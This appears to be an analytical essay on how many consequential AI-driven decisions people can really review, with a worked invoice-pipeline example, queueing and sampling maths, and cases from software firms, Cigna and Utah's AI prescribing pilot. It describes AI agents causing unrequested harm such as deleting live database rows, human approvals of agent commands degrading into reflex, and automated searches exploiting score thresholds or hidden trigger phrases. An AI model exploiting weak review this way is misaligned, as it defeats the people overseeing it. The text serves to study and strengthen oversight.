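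The argument also depends on who controls the volume of work. Naito limits it to settings where anyone may submit work, no mechanical check can establish that the work is correct, and a person or organisation answers for serious errors. Patent applications meet these conditions well, and the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. Diagnosis by a hospital's fixed staff does not meet them, because the hospital controls its caseload.

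The invoice firm is more like the hospital because it runs its own searches and could keep to five decisions a week forever. Testing ten million candidates instead of ten thousand would not add a decision, as long as the program still forwards eight. The load grows only if the firm adds pipelines, searches more often or forwards more changes for separate decisions. These are business choices, so for such a firm the proposition describes what happens if it never turns down an increase. Naito's own remedy, a cap on the work admitted to review, would make an institution turn down increases beyond a set limit.

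### Waits before capacity is full

A reviewer who spends two hours on each decision can review at most 20 in a 40-hour week. If decisions arrive at irregular times, long queues form well before the load reaches 20 a week. The reviewer is sometimes idle and sometimes faces several decisions at once, and can't use the idle hours to review decisions that haven't arrived yet.

For one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times (exponentially distributed, in the textbook model), the average wait before a review begins is

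L × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of capacity in use. With 18 decisions a week, ρ is 36/40, or 0.9, and the wait is 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18 working hours. With five decisions it is only 40 minutes. With 19 it is 38 hours, almost a full working week, and at 20 the queue grows without limit.

In the example, the load passes 80% of capacity after about five months, when the average wait is eight hours, and passes 90% two weeks later. A firm that wants most reviews to start within about a day should therefore plan for roughly 16 decisions a week per reviewer. Scheduling the searches so that their results arrive evenly would shorten the waits, and a weekly cycle makes this fairly easy.

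### How long a careful review takes

The two-hour figure is an assumption, and the best-known measured rate comes from software. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites studies suggesting that people should read no more than 200 lines of code an hour to maintain the quality of inspection. At that rate, a 400-line change would take two hours.

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much review a configuration change needs, though, because a one-line edit, such as changing "and" to "or", can change what the pipeline does. The reviewer has to spend most of the time checking the pipeline's behavior. Suppose it takes two minutes to check one processed invoice against the original. Checking fifty invoices then takes 100 minutes, which leaves 20 minutes of a two-hour review to read the proposed change and record a decision.

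Whether 50 invoices are enough depends on how rare the fault is. If a candidate mishandles one invoice in 20, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of these errors. If it mishandles one in 100, the chance is only about 40%. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 invoices, or ten hours, so in setting L the firm is partly deciding which faults it is prepared to miss.

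Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office, in which examination took longer when applications had more claims and when the office was busier. The study measured elapsed time, not the hours examiners worked. Naito notes that nobody has yet tested a combined measure of size and complexity against actual review times in patents, court filings or academic peer review.

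Reviewers may also need to read far more than the change itself. In 2026, Anthropic described a bug that had passed several human and automated reviews and took over a week to track down. The company later ran its AI reviewer on the faulty change again. Given all the related code, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the previous version, Opus 4.6, did not. A person who has to study the same code will need much longer than the length of the change suggests.

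The invoice firm could measure its own limits. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and recording how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how many planted errors they catch. Naito proposes plotting errors against workload and staying below the point where errors start to rise. Either method would take some weeks of record-keeping but would give the firm a meaningful value of C.

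### How fast the load can rise

Anthropic has reported growth at a rate comparable to doubling every quarter. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the company told investors that its engineers each contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to 30 September 2026 as in 2024. Measured from the middle of 2024, that is a doubling about every four and a half months. At that pace, the invoice firm's reviewer would run out of hours after about nine months instead of six.

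The growth was probably very uneven. The Decoder reported an eightfold increase over 2024 for the second quarter of 2026. If the two figures measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next.

This figure is per engineer, so it already accounts for hiring. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. If carefully reading each engineer's code had taken one hour per day in 2024, it would now take 45 hours per day at the same speed. Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, but they clearly cannot be reading all of it that carefully.

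The number of code contributions does not show how many configuration decisions were made. The prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes, and one decision about a pipeline may cover thousands of lines or none. The machine work behind each decision can grow even faster than the number of contributions. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of Anthropic's internal Claude use rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. These figures show how quickly AI can increase the amount of material that someone might want to review, but not how many consequential choices that material contains.

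In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code. Even if each contained only 100 lines, reading the 27 at 200 lines an hour would take 13.5 hours.

Data from a wider range of companies show slower growth, but in both the number of changes and the size of each one. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites measurements by the analytics firm Faros AI covering more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request was 154% larger. At a fixed reading speed, reviewing them would take about five times as long. Review time rose by 91%. Even if that is the time per pull request, total review time rose to less than four times its earlier level. Reviewers were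 therefore reading faster than before, or reading less of each change.

Tools meant to save reviewers time can also add to V. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), software maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests after their projects adopted an AI reviewer, with 14% more comments on each. Contributors had responded to the tool by submitting more. Quality is a concern as well as volume. In the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), about 26% of respondents called low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers a major problem.

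Rising volume evidently need not lead people to abandon review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of AI agents' pull requests that software projects merged without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human authors. But projects also merged the agents' pull requests faster than human ones in every month studied, so reviewers may have spent little time on each.

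### A range for the invoice firm

The number of consequential decisions people can review depends on the test for "consequential", the rarest fault the firm wants to catch, and how long a decision can wait. There is no general number, but a range can be estimated for a case with stated assumptions.

The firm's one reviewer has 40 hours a week and should plan to fill about 32 of them. In that time, the reviewer can review 32 decisions if each needs an hour, 16 if each needs two hours, and three if each needs ten hours, the time needed to find a fault in one invoice out of 100.

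If the firm starts with five decisions a week and the number doubles every quarter, one-hour reviews remain feasible for about eight months and two-hour reviews for about five. Ten-hour reviews are not feasible even in the first week, because five of them take 50 hours.

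## When review stops changing the result

If the invoice firm's reviewer runs out of time, they will most likely still sign every decision but check each one less. The firm's records would look the same as before.

Review is effective if the reviewer's judgment can change the result and sometimes does. It is nominal if the firm records it as done but it almost never changes anything. Review can be nominal even when the reviewer works hard, if all eight candidates on the shortlist behave alike. More often, the reviewer could reject a bad candidate but doesn't notice that it is bad.

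Effective and nominal review both approve a sound candidate. Their results differ only when the candidate is bad, so a firm can go a long time without noticing that its review has become nominal. This can be worse than no review if the firm drops other safeguards because it believes a person is checking. Naito cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position, who had no real control over the system but takes the blame when it fails.

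### How review becomes nominal

Review can become nominal without anyone deciding that it should, for example when reviewers have less time for each item. Naito reports a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were on average less likely to be valid. Patent offices presumably promote their better examiners, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

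The examiners became more lenient as well as less accurate, probably because refusing a patent takes evidence and written reasons. The invoice firm's reviewer has a similar reason to approve candidate 5, because rejecting it properly also requires writing a better score.

A reviewer with plenty of time may also check less because the system is usually right. Suppose one in 100 candidates at the invoice firm is faulty. With five two-hour reviews a week, the reviewer spends about 200 hours on reviews for each faulty candidate. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time and would make a mistake about once every 20 weeks. Naito notes that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. Lisanne Bainbridge made the general point in the 1980s that automation leaves people to watch a machine that usually works and to step in when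 it fails in an unfamiliar way, and that people are bad at both tasks.

People can also come to trust AI output because it looks good. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) summarizes a New Relic survey in which technology leaders rated AI-written code above their own staff's work for clean structure and consistent style. Most teams said they often put such code into use without checking it line by line. The survey also found that AI-written code caused nearly twice as many critical faults in operation as human-written code that colleagues had reviewed. New Relic sells software for monitoring running systems, so it benefits if companies conclude that reading code is not enough.

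The decline may not show in a firm's own records. Suppose the invoice firm makes 250 decisions a year and 25 of them involve a faulty candidate.

| Share of faults the reviewer catches | Faults caught and recorded | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 20% | 5 | 20 |

A manager who sees rejections fall from 20 a year to five can't tell from the log whether the search has improved or reviewers are missing more errors, and might reasonably conclude that the search has improved. Naito shows the problem algebraically. If *V* outputs each have a probability *p* of containing an error, and reviewers detect a share *d* of the errors, the institution sees *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*). It can respond only to the errors it sees, and it can't distinguish a fall in *d* from a fall in *p*.

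Reviewers can also lose their knowledge of the work. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before adding it to the shared code. But 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge what else a change might affect.

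The people who submit the code may not know it well either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. It found that writing code with AI increased the burden on reviewers, partly because submitters took too little responsibility for their code.

At the invoice firm, a reviewer who once processed invoices by hand knows why a small supplier might leave out the purchase-order number. A successor who has only approved configurations may see nothing wrong with returning those invoices.

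### A dangerous command in a routine session

Habit is another cause. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large controlled study of how carefully people approve a coding agent's actions. The agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Most commands are routine, but some can delete data or send it outside the company.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study measured how they handled permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated classifier, which is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed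 outside the user's own environment.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only six that the check allowed. The table's remaining cells were calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
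| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Commands that were hard for the software to catch seem to have been hard for people too, so these testers would have been a poor backup.

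Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. This would be expected if approving becomes a habit, but the drop may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, if they were the ones who approved fastest. Testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure. They may have brought the habit from other software, or never thought of reading the prompts as part of the job.

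Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It had a commercial reason to want the check to perform better, since by its own figures, business customers who use the check submit about 25% more pull requests. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the test conditions could have widened it, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. However, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, so real users could be even less attentive.

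The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 but been useless, so the 89% means little without the rate at which the check blocks safe commands. Anthropic gives a rough indication of this from one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

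### Rejecting commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the low rejection rate alone doesn't prove it. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the rest are fine, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9% of them. The planted commands are much better evidence because every one of them should have been rejected.

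Claude Code users approve almost every command but reject 39% of the plans they are shown. A plan describes what the agent will do before it starts, and users often have their own views about that. Each permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of one technical step, and users may answer dozens or hundreds a day.

The two rates do not show that people review plans well. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, and users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds. No one tested how many users would find a dangerous step deliberately added to a plan.

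The invoice firm's weekly choice is more like approving a plan than answering a permission prompt. It is infrequent, it is the reviewer's main task that day, and it concerns what the pipeline should do. The reviewer will probably do better than 13.6%, at least while there are few pipelines. If the firm splits each configuration into 64 changes and asks for a yes or no on each, the weekly choice becomes a stream of permission prompts.

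### Firms where review became stricter

The best data from software companies suggest that too much work does not always make review nominal. If it did, more code changes should be going through by now with fewer objections, and the data show the opposite. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton studied hundreds of companies through records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. The companies adopted AI coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared code changes at companies that had adopted agents with those at companies that had not yet adopted them. This comparison assumes that the companies would otherwise have followed similar paths.

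The study's August version covers 718 companies up to March 2026. After a company adopted agents, the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026).

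In the November version, which covers 655 companies up to August 2026, both the volume of work and the amount of reviewing had grown further (Woodruff, 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*).

| Change after adopting AI agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to merging (August) or approval (November) | +49% | +56.1% |
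| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

Part of the added time was waiting, but the active part of each review also took 58.5% longer. More comments and more returned work are signs of effective review, because they show reviewers changing what goes into use. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff, a software writer, had claimed two days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without proper checks, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

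The companies kept up by moving people into review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent writing code fell by 22.7% and labour spent reviewing it rose by 43.4%, almost exactly as much as the number of lines did. The companies raised C in the condition V × L ≤ C instead of letting the time for each line fall. Automated reviewers contributed fairly little. In the August data, 80% of the companies used some form of AI review, but Infobae reports that AI wrote only 23% of the comments.

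A company can't do this indefinitely, because it eventually runs out of programmers to move. It may also run out of people who know the code. In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff concludes that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system, a number that a company can't increase just by hiring. Many of those people presumably learned the code by writing it, and they now write less.

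Reviewers could also be catching a smaller share of faulty changes than before, even though the amount of work they return has doubled. This would happen if, for example, AI agents had made faulty changes three times as common. The steady number of bug reports is evidence against this, though bug reports do not measure serious failures directly. Woodruff points out that a company that pays to track its engineers is probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages. Jellyfish, which has a business interest in how companies manage AI coding, said of an early version of the study that code quality did not seem to be suffering.

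In a broader comparison of developers, researchers from MIT and the Wharton School also found that work is held up after the code is written. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, agents working alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by only 20%. The researchers attributed the gap to human bottlenecks. However, delay alone could produce these figures, so they do not show that reviewers were catching more faults.

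Reviews can also slow down while some changes get no review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. From each company's period of lowest AI use to its period of highest use, the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. If the total number of pull requests grew by more than 31.3%, the unreviewed share fell. Even so, a company's average review time leaves out the changes that nobody reviewed.

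Chen and Stratton's engineers mostly reviewed code they knew, for products their employer sold, and could send work back with comments, whereas Anthropic's testers approved single commands in a project that was not theirs. Overload therefore does not have to turn review into a formality if a firm protects its reviewers' time and assigns reviews to people who know the system, though the firm has to accept slower releases.

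### Telling effective from nominal review

Many companies don't collect the data they would need to know which kind of review they have. In the LeadDev survey, 24% of respondents said their organization tracked no measures of code review, and only 22% said it tracked the defects that reviewers missed.

Time per decision is the easiest measure to collect, and it can show that a review was too short. If checking 50 invoices takes 100 minutes, a reviewer who approves a candidate after five minutes cannot have checked them all. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer checked everything, because they may have left the page open during lunch.

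Fast decisions can also have innocent explanations. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent reached a final decision ten times faster than people's, and noted that this raises doubts about how deeply anyone reviewed them. However, the same developer often runs the agent and reviews its work. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 agent-written pull requests in which a single developer did both the reviewing and the fixing in 78.9% of cases. A developer who asked for the change and watched the agent make it may need little more time to judge it.

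Companies also have a strong reason to make reviews look fast. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its present pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as quickly as coding. A manager who sees those figures may well set a target for review time. Woodruff notes that if reviewers stopped reading, the average review time would fall just as it would if they had better tools.

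The override rate is the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change. A rate near zero is a reason to look more closely, but the right rate depends on how many proposals are faulty. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are faulty. A careful reviewer who catches 18 of them and rejects nothing else has an override rate of 1.8%. A careless reviewer who rejects 18 proposals at random has the same rate but will probably catch none of the faulty ones.

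An approval rate can reveal little about what extra reviewers contribute. Developers merged 81.2% of the agent-written pull requests handled by one person and 80.3% of those handled by several. The extra people might have added nothing, or they might have rejected different changes and improved many that they accepted. The work also differed, since single reviewers mostly handled new features and larger groups mostly handled repairs.

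Override rates are more useful when a firm compares them across conditions. If a reviewer rejects 10% of candidates in quiet weeks and 2% in busy ones, and the candidates are of similar quality, the workload is probably affecting the decisions. A firm can also compare decisions made early and late in the day. Neither comparison can detect a reviewer who is equally inattentive all the time.

Low override rates can also understate the effect of reviewing human work, because people may take more care when they know a colleague will read what they submit. Review has no such influence on a search program unless the firm feeds the rejections back into the search.

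Another test, though an inconclusive one, is whether the reviewer ever picks a candidate other than the top scorer. If the invoice firm's reviewer picks the top scorer in all 50 weeks of a year, the review looks nominal, but the top scorer might have been the best each time, and the reviewer might have been ready to reject a bad one. Frequent departures from the top score don't prove judgment either, since the die-rolling reviewer departs from it in seven weeks out of eight.

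The firm can learn more by sometimes giving a second reviewer the same eight candidates in random order, with the evidence about each but no scores or ranking. Two people choosing at random would agree one time in eight. If the reviewers agree much more often than that, they are probably responding to something in the candidates. They could still both miss the same problem, for example by never looking at the invoices that a candidate returns.

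The most direct test is to plant errors, as in Anthropic's study. The firm slips a candidate with a known fault into the shortlist, ideally with the top score, and records whether the reviewer picks it. The firm also has to make sure the candidate cannot go into service if the reviewer misses the fault. It should also count the sound candidates the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise pass.

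Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch faults that somebody thought of. A reviewer may catch every candidate that returns too many invoices and still miss two harmless-looking changes that interact badly. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, especially if the same person writes them all. Knowing that some errors are planted can keep reviewers alert, but the measured catch rate may then not hold if the firm stops planting them.

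Small firms will also struggle to measure the catch rate precisely. If the invoice firm plants one faulty candidate a month and the reviewer catches nine of the 12 in a year, the measured rate is 75%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%.

Firms can check the tests against what happens later. The team that develops Claude Code tracks how many human approvals and comments each change receives and how long changes wait for a person, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*. It also tracks how often it undoes changes and how many incidents occur, since a rise in either would mean the time saved on review had gone into repairs. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by over 40%. Much of that team's checking is automated, so the improvement does not show how well its human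 reviewers perform. Outcomes also reveal a fault only after someone notices it, which could take weeks at the invoice firm because the customers who process the returned invoices by hand may not know that the pipeline used to handle them.

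## Deciding many changes at once: bundles, samples and advance approval

The invoice firm's reviewer has time for about 16 two-hour decisions a week, and the search could easily propose several times as many changes. Batching saves time by making one decision cover many changes. The reviewer might approve a bundle of changes together, check a random sample and accept the rest, or approve a range of changes before the search makes them. Each method weakens at least one of the limits that a human choice can set on rate, direction or errors.

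### Bundles

Ten separate yes-or-no decisions can supply up to ten bits of selection, but one decision on a bundle of ten changes supplies at most one bit. A firm that releases one such bundle a week makes 52 decisions a year and can introduce 520 changes. Bundling limits the number of releases but not how much changes in each, and it gives the reviewer little control over the direction of those changes.

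A reviewer can also have good reason to approve a bundle that contains a change they know is bad. Suppose nine of the ten changes save $100 a month each. The tenth saves $50 by returning every invoice in a foreign currency, which costs customers $300 in extra work. The whole bundle saves $950, which is more than the $300 it costs customers, so a reviewer who cares about customers as much as the firm should approve it if the only alternative is to reject the whole bundle. A search that assembles bundles by score will tend to include such a change because it raises the bundle's score.

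Larger bundles are more likely to contain a fault. If each change independently has a 2% chance of being faulty, about 18% of ten-change bundles and 64% of fifty-change bundles will contain at least one faulty change. A reviewer who refused every bundle with a known fault would refuse most of the large ones.

Changes can also interact. Ten changes form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and any pair could cause trouble as the two changes to blank amounts did. Checking them all at an hour per pair would take more than a working week. Including larger groups, there are 1,013 combinations.

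Bundles have one advantage over separate decisions here, because the reviewer can test all ten changes together, in the version that customers will get.

If that test fails, however, the cause could be any of the ten changes or any of the 45 pairs of changes. If a single change caused the failure, the reviewer can find it in at most four rounds by splitting the bundle in half, testing both halves and repeating the process with the half that fails. If the failure requires two changes together, a random split into two groups of five has a five-in-nine chance of separating them, and both halves then pass. Removing one suspected change is also risky, because nobody has tested the other nine without it.

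### Fifty denials in ten seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna had for years rejected claims in bundles. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software compared each claim with a list of the procedures the company accepted for each illness, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50. Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

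That is about 100 hours of work. Spending ten minutes on each patient's file would have taken 50,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 145 doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said that reviewing every denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

If the former employees' accounts are right, the signatures did almost nothing to limit the denials. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds can sign 18,000 in an hour. A doctor can't find a mistake in a file without opening it, and anyone who knew which claims the software had flagged could predict the decisions.

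People at Cigna made their real choices when they wrote the list. In 2014, officials considered adding a test for nerve damage that the company had been paying for without review. They estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year, save about $2.4 million and "create a negative customer experience", and they added the test. That one decision had far more effect than thousands of signatures, and it served the insurer's aims more than the patients'.

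Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it would never have heard about most of the wrongful denials. One patient, a doctor, appealed over a $350 blood test. Cigna rejected his appeal, but he won seven months after the test, when an outside doctor read his medical record. According to ProPublica, a US House committee asked Cigna for documents after the first report, and several state and federal regulators also looked into the practice. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members sued in California, arguing that the company had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

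Cigna's doctors decided on individual claims, and the software was a simple matching list, so the case applies only partly to AI configurations. But it shows that a firm can meet a requirement for human sign-off, at least on paper, with almost no time spent on review.

### How many items to check

A reviewer who can't check everything can check a random sample carefully. Suppose a share *p* of the pipeline's invoices is faulty. The chance that one random invoice is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random invoices are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The firm wants *n* to be large enough that a clean sample would be unlikely if faults were really that common. With the usual threshold of 5%, this means

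(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a fault rate of 1%, *n* is 299. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, *n* is approximately 3/*p*.

| Fault rate to rule out | Invoices to check, if none is faulty | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

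These numbers apply only if the reviewer finds no faults. If one of the 299 invoices is faulty, the firm can no longer rule out a rate of 1%. To allow for one fault, it would have to plan a sample of 473.

The size of the batch hardly matters. A clean sample of 299 rules out a 1% fault rate equally well whether the pipeline has processed 10,000 invoices or ten million. Sampling therefore appeals to a firm whose review load keeps doubling, because the reviewer still needs only ten hours.

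"95% confident" means only that if 1% of the invoices were faulty, a sample of 299 would contain no faulty ones less than 5% of the time. A firm that released a configuration with a 1% fault rate every week, and checked each one this way, would still find no faults in two or three samples a year on average. Even a fault rate just under 1% would leave almost 100,000 faulty invoices in ten million.

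Sampling limits the rate of change only if the firm holds each release until the reviewer has finished. It gives the reviewer no more say over the direction of change than a bundle does, because the reviewer can only pass or fail what the search has produced. Sampling helps catch errors, mainly common ones.

A fault that affects one invoice in 100 and loses $5 each time costs an average of five cents per invoice. A fault that affects one in 100,000 and sends $500,000 to the wrong account costs an average of $5 per invoice. A sample of 299 invoices has a 95% chance of including the first fault but only a 0.3% chance of including the second, which does a hundred times as much damage on average. If the firm can guess where severe faults would occur, it can check every invoice there, such as every payment to a new bank account, and only a few of the rest. That doesn't help with a severe fault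 in a place nobody thought of.

Deliberately hidden faults are worse still, because they may never appear in the sample. If a pipeline pays any invoice that contains a particular phrase, and only a fraudster knows the phrase, no sample of last month's invoices will include it. A fixed sample is also a poor test of a search, because the search will favor candidates that happen to do well on those invoices. The firm should draw a new sample of invoices after each search finishes.

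A sample of the pipeline's output has a fair chance of revealing a faulty change, because one faulty change can show up in many invoices. A sample of the changes themselves is much less likely to reveal it. If the search makes 64 changes a week and the reviewer reads six at random, the reviewer has only a 9% chance of reading the edit that turned "and" into "or".

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is reducing physician review of an AI prescribing system in steps, the last of which relies on samples. In October 2026, the state let the company Nolla Health start a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments, a task that normally requires a licensed person. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*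 (2026), a physician checks every prescription in advance until the system has treated 100 patients. The system then prescribes for another 400 without waiting for approval, and a physician reviews those cases afterwards. From then on, physicians check a sample of at least 10%.

According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the company can move to each new step only if the AI's prescriptions agree with the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time. The system must also miss no "hard stops", cases where the patient is not eligible for the drug and a physician has to take over immediately.

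If the system misses no hard stops among 100 patients, the formula above rules out a miss in more than about 3% of patients. But only ineligible patients test whether the system catches hard stops. If ten of the 100 are ineligible, the system could have a perfect record and still have a true miss rate of a quarter among such patients. After 500 patients, 50 of them ineligible, that rate could still be about 6%. The agreement figure is also imprecise, since 95 agreements in 100 cases could come from a true rate anywhere between 89% and 98%.

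Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those cases resembled real patients and the results were good, the tests are much stronger evidence than the first 100 prescriptions.

The last stage is poor at detecting rare harm. If the service treats 1,000 patients a month and one case in 1,000 has a serious error, about one patient a month would be affected, and a 10% sample would take ten months on average to include one. That may be acceptable for this service because the system can choose among only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Patients also check in every week and can message a physician, so many errors should be found without the sample.

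Much of the safety here comes from the limited list of drugs, which keeps the rare errors from being severe. KSL reports that Nolla is also exploring birth control. Some contraceptive pills cause dangerous blood clots in a small number of women, and checking one prescription in ten would be a much poorer safeguard against those clots.

Results from an earlier Utah pilot suggest that the 95% requirement could be hard to meet. In that pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. If Utah counted agreement the same way for Nolla, a 91% rate would keep the company in the first stage.

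A record of this kind also comes from one version of a system. If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, the physicians' agreement with the old model would be weaker evidence about the new one. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned, according to TechTarget, that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. Evidence from staged review of a pipeline that changes every week would be out of date almost as soon as the firm collected it, unless the firm limits the kinds of changes allowed.

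### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Medical device regulators can approve some changes in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can release any change that follows it without applying again. For example, a company could use images from new machines to retrain software that reads X-rays, provided that the software's accuracy stays above an agreed level.

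Utah's contract with Nolla sets similar limits. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) permits only the services described in the company's approved proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. Whether an updated model needs an amendment would depend on how precisely the proposal describes the system.

The invoice firm could write its own plan that lets the search change models and prompts in the first three components but forbids changes to the payment component, permissions, the score or the plan itself. Each new version would first have to process 3,000 old invoices without making a wrong payment and return no more than 1% of them. The firm already knows the right outcome for these invoices, so a program can check the results in minutes.

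Such a plan sets no limit on the number of rounds, so the search could go through a thousand versions before the reviewer's next working day. People set the range, and the search selects versions within it by score. Ten optional changes that each looked harmless when the reviewer approved them allow 1,024 configurations. Three components, each with a choice of ten models and twenty prompts, allow eight million.

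The search will tend to use everything the plan allows, as it does with a fixed threshold for routine changes. With a limit of 1%, the pipeline will probably return exactly 1% of invoices, including some it could have handled. The reviewer should judge a plan by the worst configuration it permits, because a typical one is a poor guide to where the search will end up.

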